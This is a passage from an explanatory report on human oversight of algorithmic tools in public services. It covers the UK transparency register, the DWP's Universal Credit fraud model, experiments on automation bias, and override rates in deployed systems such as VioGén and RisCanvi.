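Enforcement within central government is mild. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments that seek approval for certain high-risk or important spending must explain how they will meet the commitment to publish. Those that say they will not meet it must give reasons, but this does not automatically block the spending.

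The number of records is also a poor measure of how much of the government's most consequential decision-making they cover. In November 2026, the register's listing, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, included a mortgage repayment calculator and a chatbot about data protection fees alongside tools that assess the risk of reoffending or of benefit fraud. Each tool counts as one entry, but a poor record for a tool that affects how the probation service treats someone could matter far more than a missing record for the calculator.

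The Warm Home Discount tool lets the energy department issue rebates on energy bills without an application. Most recipients have no reason to want an official to check their rebate. People the tool wrongly leaves out need someone to find them, but a reviewer who sees only the tool's list of recipients cannot identify them.

### Withheld information at the Department for Work and Pensions

The benefit record appeared 22 months after the government made such records mandatory. While the department was still testing machine learning on requests for advances, an MP asked whether it would publish how the algorithms worked. The minister answered that there were no plans to do so, according to the reply reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, reports in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that the department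 refused many freedom-of-information requests about automation. The charity believes that the department's published accounts then confirmed for the first time that it was using machine learning to detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

The department later tested the model for unfair treatment but withheld the results. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* quotes the department's reason, that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". The department was still finalising its transparency records in April 2025, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). That July it published a fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and went on using the model. It could probably have published something earlier,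 since either the danger from fraudsters was smaller than it had claimed or it found a way to leave out the sensitive parts.

Campaigners obtained other information through their own requests. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reports that internal documents showed statistically significant disparities in the model's results. The department believes concerns of discrimination are minimal, and resolving this disagreement would require outcome data. Big Brother Watch also alleges that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, redacted documents heavily, and now withholds some information that it used to release. The department apparently also withheld the programming languages used.

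The December 2025 record fits this complaint. The department withholds 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. Some of the secrecy achieves little. The department withholds the model's name in one field but gives it in another and in the record's title. It also withholds the model's architecture but discloses that the model is a supervised binary classifier, which means it learned from past cases to sort requests into two groups.

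There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the department listed every feature that raises a fraud score, applicants could change their answers to avoid suspicion. The government's exemptions policy lets departments withhold such details, but in most cases it recommends a broader description rather than none. It also advises departments to give a general reason when they withhold a whole field, and its own example does so in a few sentences. The benefit record cites only the section number. The standard's guidance adds that information on how staff use a tool in making decisions may be safe to publish even where technical details are not.

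The record's most important omission for oversight is the scale of use. It states that the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and Big Brother Watch estimates that the model scores around a million requests a year, but neither figure shows how many requests reach an employee. If the department referred 1% of a million requests, its employees would have 10,000 to review. At 10%, they would have 100,000, and the same number of staff would have a tenth of the time for each. It is difficult to see how an applicant could use the number of referrals to avoid detection, although an organised group might use it to estimate how likely a false claim was to attract attention.

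The Home Office has also disclosed details mainly under pressure. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes a year of freedom-of-information requests before the Home Office released some information about a tool that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement.

### Trust and perceived fairness

Governments usually present such records as a way to earn public trust. Before the British standard launched, the research company BritainThinks asked a varied group of citizens which transparency measures would improve their understanding of public-sector algorithms and their trust in them. Its report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, found that participants prioritized information that people can find and understand, including people without an internet connection. An online register does not help people who are offline. According to the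 Open Government Partnership, work on the standard also suggested that the public may not actively look for this information. This supports having a detailed tier for specialists, but records are unlikely to raise trust among people who don't read them.

*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (Naomi Aoki, 2021) reports an online experiment in Japan on attitudes to AI that helps prepare nursing care plans. Assuring people that humans were still involved in the decisions increased their trust. Respondents judged the service from a description, without using it or seeing whether its care plans were good.

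In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical public decisions. They varied the type of decision, the data, the errors and how people governed the algorithm, to estimate the separate effect of each. Having a human in the loop made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was largest for especially important decisions, such as those on parole, policing and health care.

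People may reasonably value a person's involvement because it gives them somebody to talk to or because they expect that person to correct mistakes. But if merely mentioning a human makes decisions seem more legitimate while serious errors remain likely, an organisation can gain trust without improving its decisions. Officials who want the public's approval would then have little incentive to pay for better review. Invented scenarios can overstate this effect, because someone whose benefit has just stopped may care less about who was involved than about getting the money back.

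Future research could test whether detailed records change people's views in the same way. A vague assurance might raise trust more than an accurate record showing ten minutes per case and a high error rate, so it would look better in a survey that measured only trust. A better study would describe effective review to some people and nominal review to others, then check whether the first group had more trust.

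The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it completed an evaluation of how its records affect public understanding and trust, but it gives no results. It reports that it "analysed published records", which could show whether the records are clear or complete, but not whether they increased trust. To learn that, the Service would have to ask people, preferably including some who had not seen a record.

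### Humanwashing

"Humanwashing" means using a person's presence to make an automated system seem safer, fairer or more accountable than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the term for misleading environmental claims. Humanwashing differs from nominal review, which is a fault in the procedure. An office could have nominal review and tell nobody about it, or have competent reviewers and exaggerate how much they check.

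The vague claims that *Humanwashing* criticizes are hard to challenge because they can be literally true. The badly run office in the earlier example could say without lying that an officer makes every final decision, because the officer does click the button. But readers would assume that the officer has read the file and can change the result.

Public records can make this problem worse because a statement in an official register looks as though someone has checked it. The British guidance describes clearance within the publishing body and feedback from the team that runs the standard, but not an inspection of how officers work. Senior managers and communications staff may review the text before publication, and they have an interest in making the oversight sound thorough.

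Dismissing the benefit record as humanwashing would be unfair, because an organisation that wanted only the appearance of review would have little reason to hide the risk score and mix in control cases. The department's description of human intervention as its "ultimate safeguard" is more questionable. The procedure may be good, but the department has not shown that it works, because it publishes nothing about how often the employees make mistakes.

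Defenders of the registers can argue that even a thin record gives outsiders a starting point, because they learn from it that a system exists, which team runs it and which senior official is responsible. After a disclosure in the department's accounts confirmed campaigners' suspicions about the benefit model, questions in Parliament, further requests and a published fairness assessment followed. This sequence does not prove that the questions caused the publication, but people had to know about the model before they could ask for its fairness results.

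According to the guidance, writing a record can also reveal problems early and help senior officials understand the tools they are responsible for. A manager who has to enter "N/A" under training might ask why there is none. These benefits are plausible, but examples of tools that departments changed after completing the form would make the claim more convincing.

Following up on a public record takes time, expertise and sometimes lawyers. Big Brother Watch and Privacy International can pursue a department for a year, but a claimant who needs money this week cannot. A completed record may even discourage scrutiny if journalists and MPs take it as a sign that someone has dealt with the matter.

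A thin record is more useful when it contains claims that somebody could check. "A human is always involved" is too vague for a freedom-of-information request to disprove. The benefit department makes a more specific claim, that employees receive a mixture of high-risk and control cases without seeing a score. An MP can ask what share of the cases are controls, an auditor can check whether the screen shows a score, and an employee who does see a score can contradict the record.

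## What experiments with reviewers found

Experiments can supply evidence that public records leave out, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. They can plant an error, see whether a reviewer corrects it, and compare the result with the decisions that people and the system each make alone. Researchers often simulate the system, so the results of those experiments show how people respond to advice, not how well a real product works.

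### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were members of the public whose performance the researchers had already measured. To imitate work, each had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To imitate repaying a loan, each had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

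A 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the size of each group. About a third of the professionals (460) decided alone. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

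The professionals nevertheless followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and rated it as equally fair. They followed neither very closely. Even when a system made its strongest recommendation, they chose the recommended applicant only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. How much people said they relied on the system did not predict how often they followed it, so an office may learn little by asking its reviewers whether they defer to the software.

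The advice changed few individual choices, but it did affect discrimination. Without a system, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. Those who used the discriminatory system chose Italians less often. Those who used the fair system no longer favoured women, but the Germans among them still favoured Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that the discriminatory system introduced a bias against women. In their detailed analysis, they find that it mainly offset an existing preference for women, but that when male professionals were choosing, it went further and produced a bias against women. The detailed account is more informative because it separates the results by who was choosing.

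Earlier summaries of the study also differ. In *Fair decision making* (2024), the EU Policy Lab, the part of the Centre that ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Lab stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Both statements fit a figure of 55%, but readers of the first might wrongly conclude that a discriminatory system does no harm if a person makes the choice. In the conference paper, the researchers concluded that people overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences affected choices about as strongly when people had no system at all.

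Professionals who hired without advice picked applicants who completed 59.1 sums on average, no better than random choice. With advice from either system, the average was 59.9. Always following the fair system would have raised it to 61.2, and always following the discriminatory one to 64.8. The lending results were similar. The systems' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the systems on a separate set of applicants. Still, the discriminatory system was more accurate, so a professional who cared only about performance had a reason to follow it.

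Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". A reviewer who thinks this way may notice discrimination but not regard it as an error. Others believed they could judge an applicant's individual situation better than a machine, but their results do not support this. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

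The experiment is good evidence that a human decision-maker does not automatically remove discrimination. It is weaker evidence about experienced recruiters or loan officers, because predicting how many sums a stranger can do uses little of their expertise. The interviewees were volunteers, nine of them Italian, so their views may not be typical.

### Biased recommendations for résumés

A University of Washington study found that people followed biased advice far more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check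 whether participants were paying attention.

Participants first chose without advice. In three further scenarios, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers had three language models rank résumés and copied the models' average preference for white candidates. They also reversed that preference to see whether people would follow the opposite bias. The severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

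Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| System's advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
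| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias for other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias for other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant changed their choices after seeing them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

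These results conflict less with the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's study than they seem to. The qualified candidates in the Washington study were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the system's advice to break a tie. In the Centre's study, the applicants differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had stated their preferences beforehand, so they had more reasons to disagree with the system. Reviewers may be most easily influenced when they see no strong reason in the file to choose either way.

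Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of their 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unqualified candidate. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of bias, but an employer cannot exclude decisions its staff made without paying attention. The researchers later excluded more trials because of an error in the recommendations shown to participants, leaving 1,526.

### Adjusting an algorithm's estimate

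Letting people correct a system may make them more willing to use it without making its results more accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as the family's economic status and the student's favourite subject. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and the researchers told them that the two were equally accurate on average.

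Participants who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the estimate before submitting it chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile ranks on average, compared with 17.4 for the first group.

The loss of accuracy is small, and few people would notice it in practice. The pattern of corrections is more worrying. People who could adjust estimates changed 63% of them, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they changed only 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 ranks from the truth, compared with 64% of the better estimates. When they changed the worst estimates, they also moved them by less. This happened whether the estimate came from the model or from a person.

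A likely reason is that participants had the same facts as the model. If a student from a poor family with modest ambitions had done brilliantly in the test, nothing in the profile would have shown it, and both the model and the reviewer would have guessed too low. The result is therefore better evidence about second-guessing a prediction from the same data than about investigating a case.

### Wrong advice to clinicians

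Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians, who have far more relevant training than most participants in these experiments. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers did much worse when the supposed AI product was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports that the moderately experienced readers among the 27 radiologists fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8%, nearly as low as the inexperienced ones.

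A 2025 experiment on brain scans found a similar effect among inexperienced readers but not among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI annotations. Some annotations marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false annotations, but in only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were too small to establish that experts are immune to false alarms, and an expert who ignores a false alarm may still fail to notice an aneurysm that the software missed.

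*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help. In 2019, the researchers showed 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, descriptions of invented patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Five specialists had already rated the drugs for each patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

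Each clinician judged five cases without advice and twelve with a simulated recommendation. Each recommendation came with no explanation, an uninformative sentence about diagnosis codes, a short list of features from the patient's history, or prescribing rules written by specialists. One in three recommendations was wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
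| Correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, uninformative explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, list of patient features | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Correct recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, while wrong ones made them worse. Across all twelve cases, clinicians with advice scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself.

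Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' scores most when a simple list of patient features accompanied them. This was the only kind of explanation with which scores fell significantly below the unaided score. Scores with the list were not significantly worse than scores with no explanation, so the experiment does not prove that the explanation itself caused the harm. Organisations still have a reason to test explanations on wrong outputs before counting them as a safeguard. The clinicians were no less confident when the advice was wrong, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the problem.

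Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they were not familiar with it at all. But greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy and higher confidence. The clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning seem to have resisted the system without becoming better at recognising its errors. This is only a correlation, and the clinicians rated their own familiarity.

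### When people and AI do better together

In these experiments, people working with an automated system rarely did as well as the better of the two would have done alone. A much larger body of research supports this for decisions, although it also includes tasks on which people and AI do well together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

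Results differed from the average in ways that matter for oversight. Combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance when the task was to make a decision, and did significantly better when it was to create something, such as text or an image. They gained performance when people were better than the AI at the task and lost it when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice about it.

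The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it provides little evidence about current language models. The size of the shortfall may have changed since then, because systems have become more capable and people more used to them. But in the 2026 experiment *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people still adopted a language model's wrong answers more than half the time.

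People do not defer to machines in every setting, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

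The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal to test it. The clearest evidence of selectivity came from participants who were not recruited as officials, although the work is sometimes taken as evidence that officials follow advice selectively.

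Other experiments do support the idea that people prefer advice that confirms their beliefs. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Green and Chen in which participants agreed more with an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. A reviewer with this bias would accept discriminatory outputs and object to fair ones. An average measure of trust would not reveal the bias, because too much trust in some cases can cancel out too much suspicion in others.

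Most reviewers in these experiments had difficulty telling good advice from bad. Radiologists followed bad advice, psychiatrists ignored good advice, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals mostly made the decisions they would have made anyway. These findings suggest that automation bias does not fully explain what goes wrong.

### Judging before seeing the output

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments modelled on a risk tool that prison staff use in Catalonia. Participants read witness statements about a crime and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system gave an assessment that contradicted the statements in one case out of three. Half of the participants judged the case before seeing this assessment, and the other half saw it first.

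In the first experiment, with 150 people in Spain, judging before seeing the AI's assessment helped a great deal at the start. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of people who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had just seen it.

The advantage largely disappeared when people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Many abandoned a correct judgment, and only 43% now gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen the assessment from the start. The difference was not statistically significant.

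Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Only 25 of the 150 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, and 58 gave the right one. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", which matched neither the statements nor the AI's suggestion. A log would record those 67 answers as overrides, although none corrected the error. Similarly, an officer might approve a reduced payment as a compromise between the program's refusal and the full payment that the evidence supports.

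In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries each judged nine cases, with clearer witness statements. People who judged before seeing the AI's answer again made better initial judgments when the AI was wrong. For innocent defendants, they put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who had seen the AI's answer. But after seeing the AI's wrong assessments, only 31% of the people who had judged first answered all three cases the AI got wrong correctly, compared with 30% of the other group.

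Judging first may also have had a drawback. In the first experiment, people who had not seen the AI's assessment did worse on the cases where it was right. This difference was not significant in the second experiment, which used a finer scale and more cases.

Earlier studies were more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues report that participants in another experiment by Green and Chen predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made a forecast before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise their own. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier ingredients were less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion if they had first decided for themselves. The method may therefore work for some tasks, but an office that adopts it should measure its final decisions as well as the first judgments.

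Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, with the AI as a second opinion, and that another person or a committee should resolve any conflict. They did not test this arrangement, which would keep the first judgment intact but cost more, because every disagreement would need at least two people.

### Training, test errors and accountability

A small experiment gives some support for training reviewers by letting them experience a system's failures, which takes more effort than a general warning that systems can be wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail. They still did not check everything they needed to, and the experiment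 does not show how long the effect lasts.

The evidence for training reviewers about their own biases is weaker. In a University of Washington experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before reviewing résumés, and others took it afterward. This timed sorting task measures how quickly people connect a racial group with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. The researchers reported that participants who took the test first selected candidates who did not fit common stereotypes up to 13% more often. But the individual comparisons between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the evidence is not yet strong enough for employers to rely on this training.

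Planted errors can help because they counteract people's tendency to miss rare errors. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) had people look for targets in images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. As in the image-labelling experiments, people missed more targets when these were rare. Several attempts to correct this failed, but it helped to interrupt the task with short periods in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. They then kept a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again.

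A benefits office could copy this method by giving officers a short batch of old claims each morning, with many known errors and immediate feedback. Hiding an occasional invented claim in the normal queue is different, because it might measure officers' attention without changing it. Reading a claimant's letters does not closely resemble a visual search, however, and an officer who learns from the morning batch to expect errors may still lack the evidence to recognise a new kind.

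Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy can also help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used simulated flight tasks, as in their earlier work, and told some participants that they would be accountable for particular aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of the kind automation bias causes. This supports assessing reviewers on whether their decisions were right, as the well-run benefits office does.

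Many organisations require reviewers to write reasons when they override a system. This differs from holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, because a reviewer who approves a wrong output doesn't have to explain it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that systems let users justify their overrides, but neither their experiment nor the others described here compared people who had to give reasons with people who did not. The requirement could improve the overrides reviewers still make by getting them to think each one through, or it could discourage them from correcting errors at all, as Sterz and colleagues fear. An office could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to explain only their overrides, all their decisions or none, and then checking a sample of their work instead of just counting overrides.

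### The difference between an experiment and a job

Experiments are short, so boredom, loss of skill and growing trust in a program that is usually right have little time to develop in an online session. Participants at Washington spent about 25 minutes on the whole study, and the psychiatrists judged 17 cases. An officer in the benefits office sees that many refusals in a morning and continues for months.

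Errors are also far more common in experiments. The systems shown to the radiologists, psychiatrists and mock jurors gave wrong advice in roughly a third of the relevant cases, while the program in the running example is wrong 8% of the time. Researchers need frequent errors to get a result from a few cases. But reviewers who see errors this often have more reason to stay alert, so experiments may overestimate how often people would catch rare errors at work.

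Other differences could make experimental results too pessimistic. Participants usually cannot phone an applicant, ask a colleague or request a missing document, as real reviewers sometimes can. Real reviewers may also learn which outputs tend to be wrong. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback, because organisations often don't know for a long time whether a prediction was right. That makes the experiment realistic for some jobs, but it prevents participants from improving through experience.

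Participants in online experiments also have different incentives from officials. They can disagree with a system without having to explain the decision to a manager or falling behind on a quota, and no real family goes without money if they approve a wrong refusal. Agudo and colleagues point out that few of their participants accepted wrong advice, whereas officials who use the Catalan tool almost always agree with it. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the officials' rate includes cases in which the tool was right. Even so, pressure at work could make officials agree with a tool more often than participants in an experiment would.

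Better evidence would require access to the organisations that use these systems. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington résumé study, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to obtain because it is sensitive. Employers also have little reason to let outsiders plant errors in their recruitment or to publish what their recruiters missed.

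## What data from deployed systems show

Some public agencies have published figures on how their staff respond to a system in use, or have given researchers the data. Private employers rarely do either. The most common figure is the override rate, which is around 5% or lower in three well-known European systems. Evidence from Poland and Spain suggests several explanations for these low rates other than the one critics often give, that staff approve whatever the computer produces.

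### Poland's profiling of jobseekers

Poland's tool for sorting jobseekers scored the answers to 24 questions, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. It took eight answers from existing records, such as the person's age and length of unemployment. An adviser asked the other questions in an interview and ticked the closest option on a list that the jobseeker could not see. About a third of jobseekers ended up in the lowest of the three categories, which excluded them from most training and employment schemes, and they could not appeal.

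Advisers could change the profile, but a 2015 labour ministry report found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The report also found that 49.3% of advisers had used the option at least once, so lack of awareness cannot fully explain why changes were rare.

The tool's accuracy is not a good explanation either. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) concludes that the tool failed basic methodological standards. The data about jobseekers were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of their own results. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an official evaluation also found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

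Overriding the tool took more effort than accepting its result. An adviser had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect later. Advisers were also unlikely to spend much of an interview writing a justification, because interviews were short. The average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes at most.

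The override rate also does not capture advisers' influence before the software calculated a score. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, none of them homelessness. One adviser ticked "too much competition" when she thought the problem was the lack of a registered address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" when she thought it was personal hygiene. Some advisers made sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest profile whatever the automated score. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted and others who treated the computer as the decision-maker.

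A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that even staff critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it. If an adviser picks answers that lead to the profile she wants, the log records that she agreed with the computer. Jobseekers may have gained or lost from these workarounds, but they could not object because they could not see which answers the adviser had ticked.

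*How context matters* (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated too much on cognitive limits such as automation bias. It attributes the way staff oversaw the Polish tool's algorithm to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. Automation bias may also have played some part. None of this work shows whether jobseekers were more likely to find a job if an adviser had changed their profile.

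### VioGén and RisCanvi

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence to women who have reported abuse by a partner or former partner. The risk level determines how much protection each woman receives. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025).

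Officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish foundation. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. The rate may be different today because the figure is old and the ministry introduced a new assessment protocol in 2025.

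The other 5% also do not include every disagreement. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note that an officer can raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thinks the program has overestimated the danger must leave the result unchanged, and the case counts as agreement. The rule is defensible because leaving a woman in danger without protection is much worse than protecting someone who doesn't need it. But police have limited time, so unnecessary protection for one woman can mean less for another.

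Officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, according to an AI Incident Database account of the audit. If that is right, the program's accuracy cannot fully explain the low override rate, because it does not improve when officers are busy.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection, and that her husband killed her seven weeks later. It also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Neither fact shows what the officers contribute. To measure their contribution, researchers would have to compare later violence in cases where officers raised the score with later violence in similar cases where they did not, and account for the extra protection that a higher score brings.

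RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool that Agudo and colleagues used as a model for their experiments, also has an agreement rate of about 95%, but this figure is an official's estimate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff assess inmates every six months on up to 43 risk factors. The program then rates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm. About 100 of the tool's 750 users are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, estimated in an interview that the validators' rating matches the program's in 95% of cases "if not more".

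An audit of the program makes it unlikely that accuracy alone explains this agreement. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) tested predictions of violent reoffending on data about people who left prison in 2015. The full version of the program did not give a high-risk rating to 72% of those who later returned to prison for a violent crime, and it gave one to 10% of the others. About 7% of the group reoffended violently. In 1,000 such cases, the program would make about 142 errors, missing 49 violent reoffenders and wrongly rating 93 other people as high-risk. If validators changed 5% of the ratings and every change was right, they would correct 50 of these errors and leave 92.

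This calculation is only an illustration. Camps did not say whether his 95% applies to each type of risk, and someone with a medium rating can reoffend even if the odds were judged correctly. The auditors also counted only "high" ratings as warnings and examined the program's results but not the procedures staff follow afterwards. Still, validators who change so few ratings cannot correct most of the program's mistakes, however good their judgment.

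The short version of the tool, which staff use to screen prisoners with less serious records, provides another example of this problem. It rated none of the prisoners who later broke the terms of their sentence as high-risk for doing so. A validator who accepted all of these ratings would have agreed with the program every time and identified none of those prisoners as high-risk.

According to Euronews (2024), the program's conclusions go into the report that a judge receives when a prisoner applies for parole. AlgorithmWatch reports that judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker, which makes it very difficult for an inmate to challenge the score. If the validator simply accepted the program's rating, the judge may still assume that somebody checked it.

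*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of both Spanish tools, argues that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, so it mostly gives reasons to expect deference rather than measuring it. Experimental evidence on the advice itself is more favourable. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted whether a released prisoner would return to prison, then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Their predictions became slightly more accurate after they saw it, and those with relevant training, including professionals who use RisCanvi, did better than people recruited online. Some of the agreement with RisCanvi in Catalan prisons may therefore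 be justified.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether the county should investigate. They can disagree with the score, but they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a score in the highest range.

A technical fault made it possible to test whether staff noticed errors in the tool's scores. For a time after the tool's launch in 2016, the software calculated some of its inputs wrongly, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared calls that had the same displayed score but different correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a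 supervisor's approval to depart from it.

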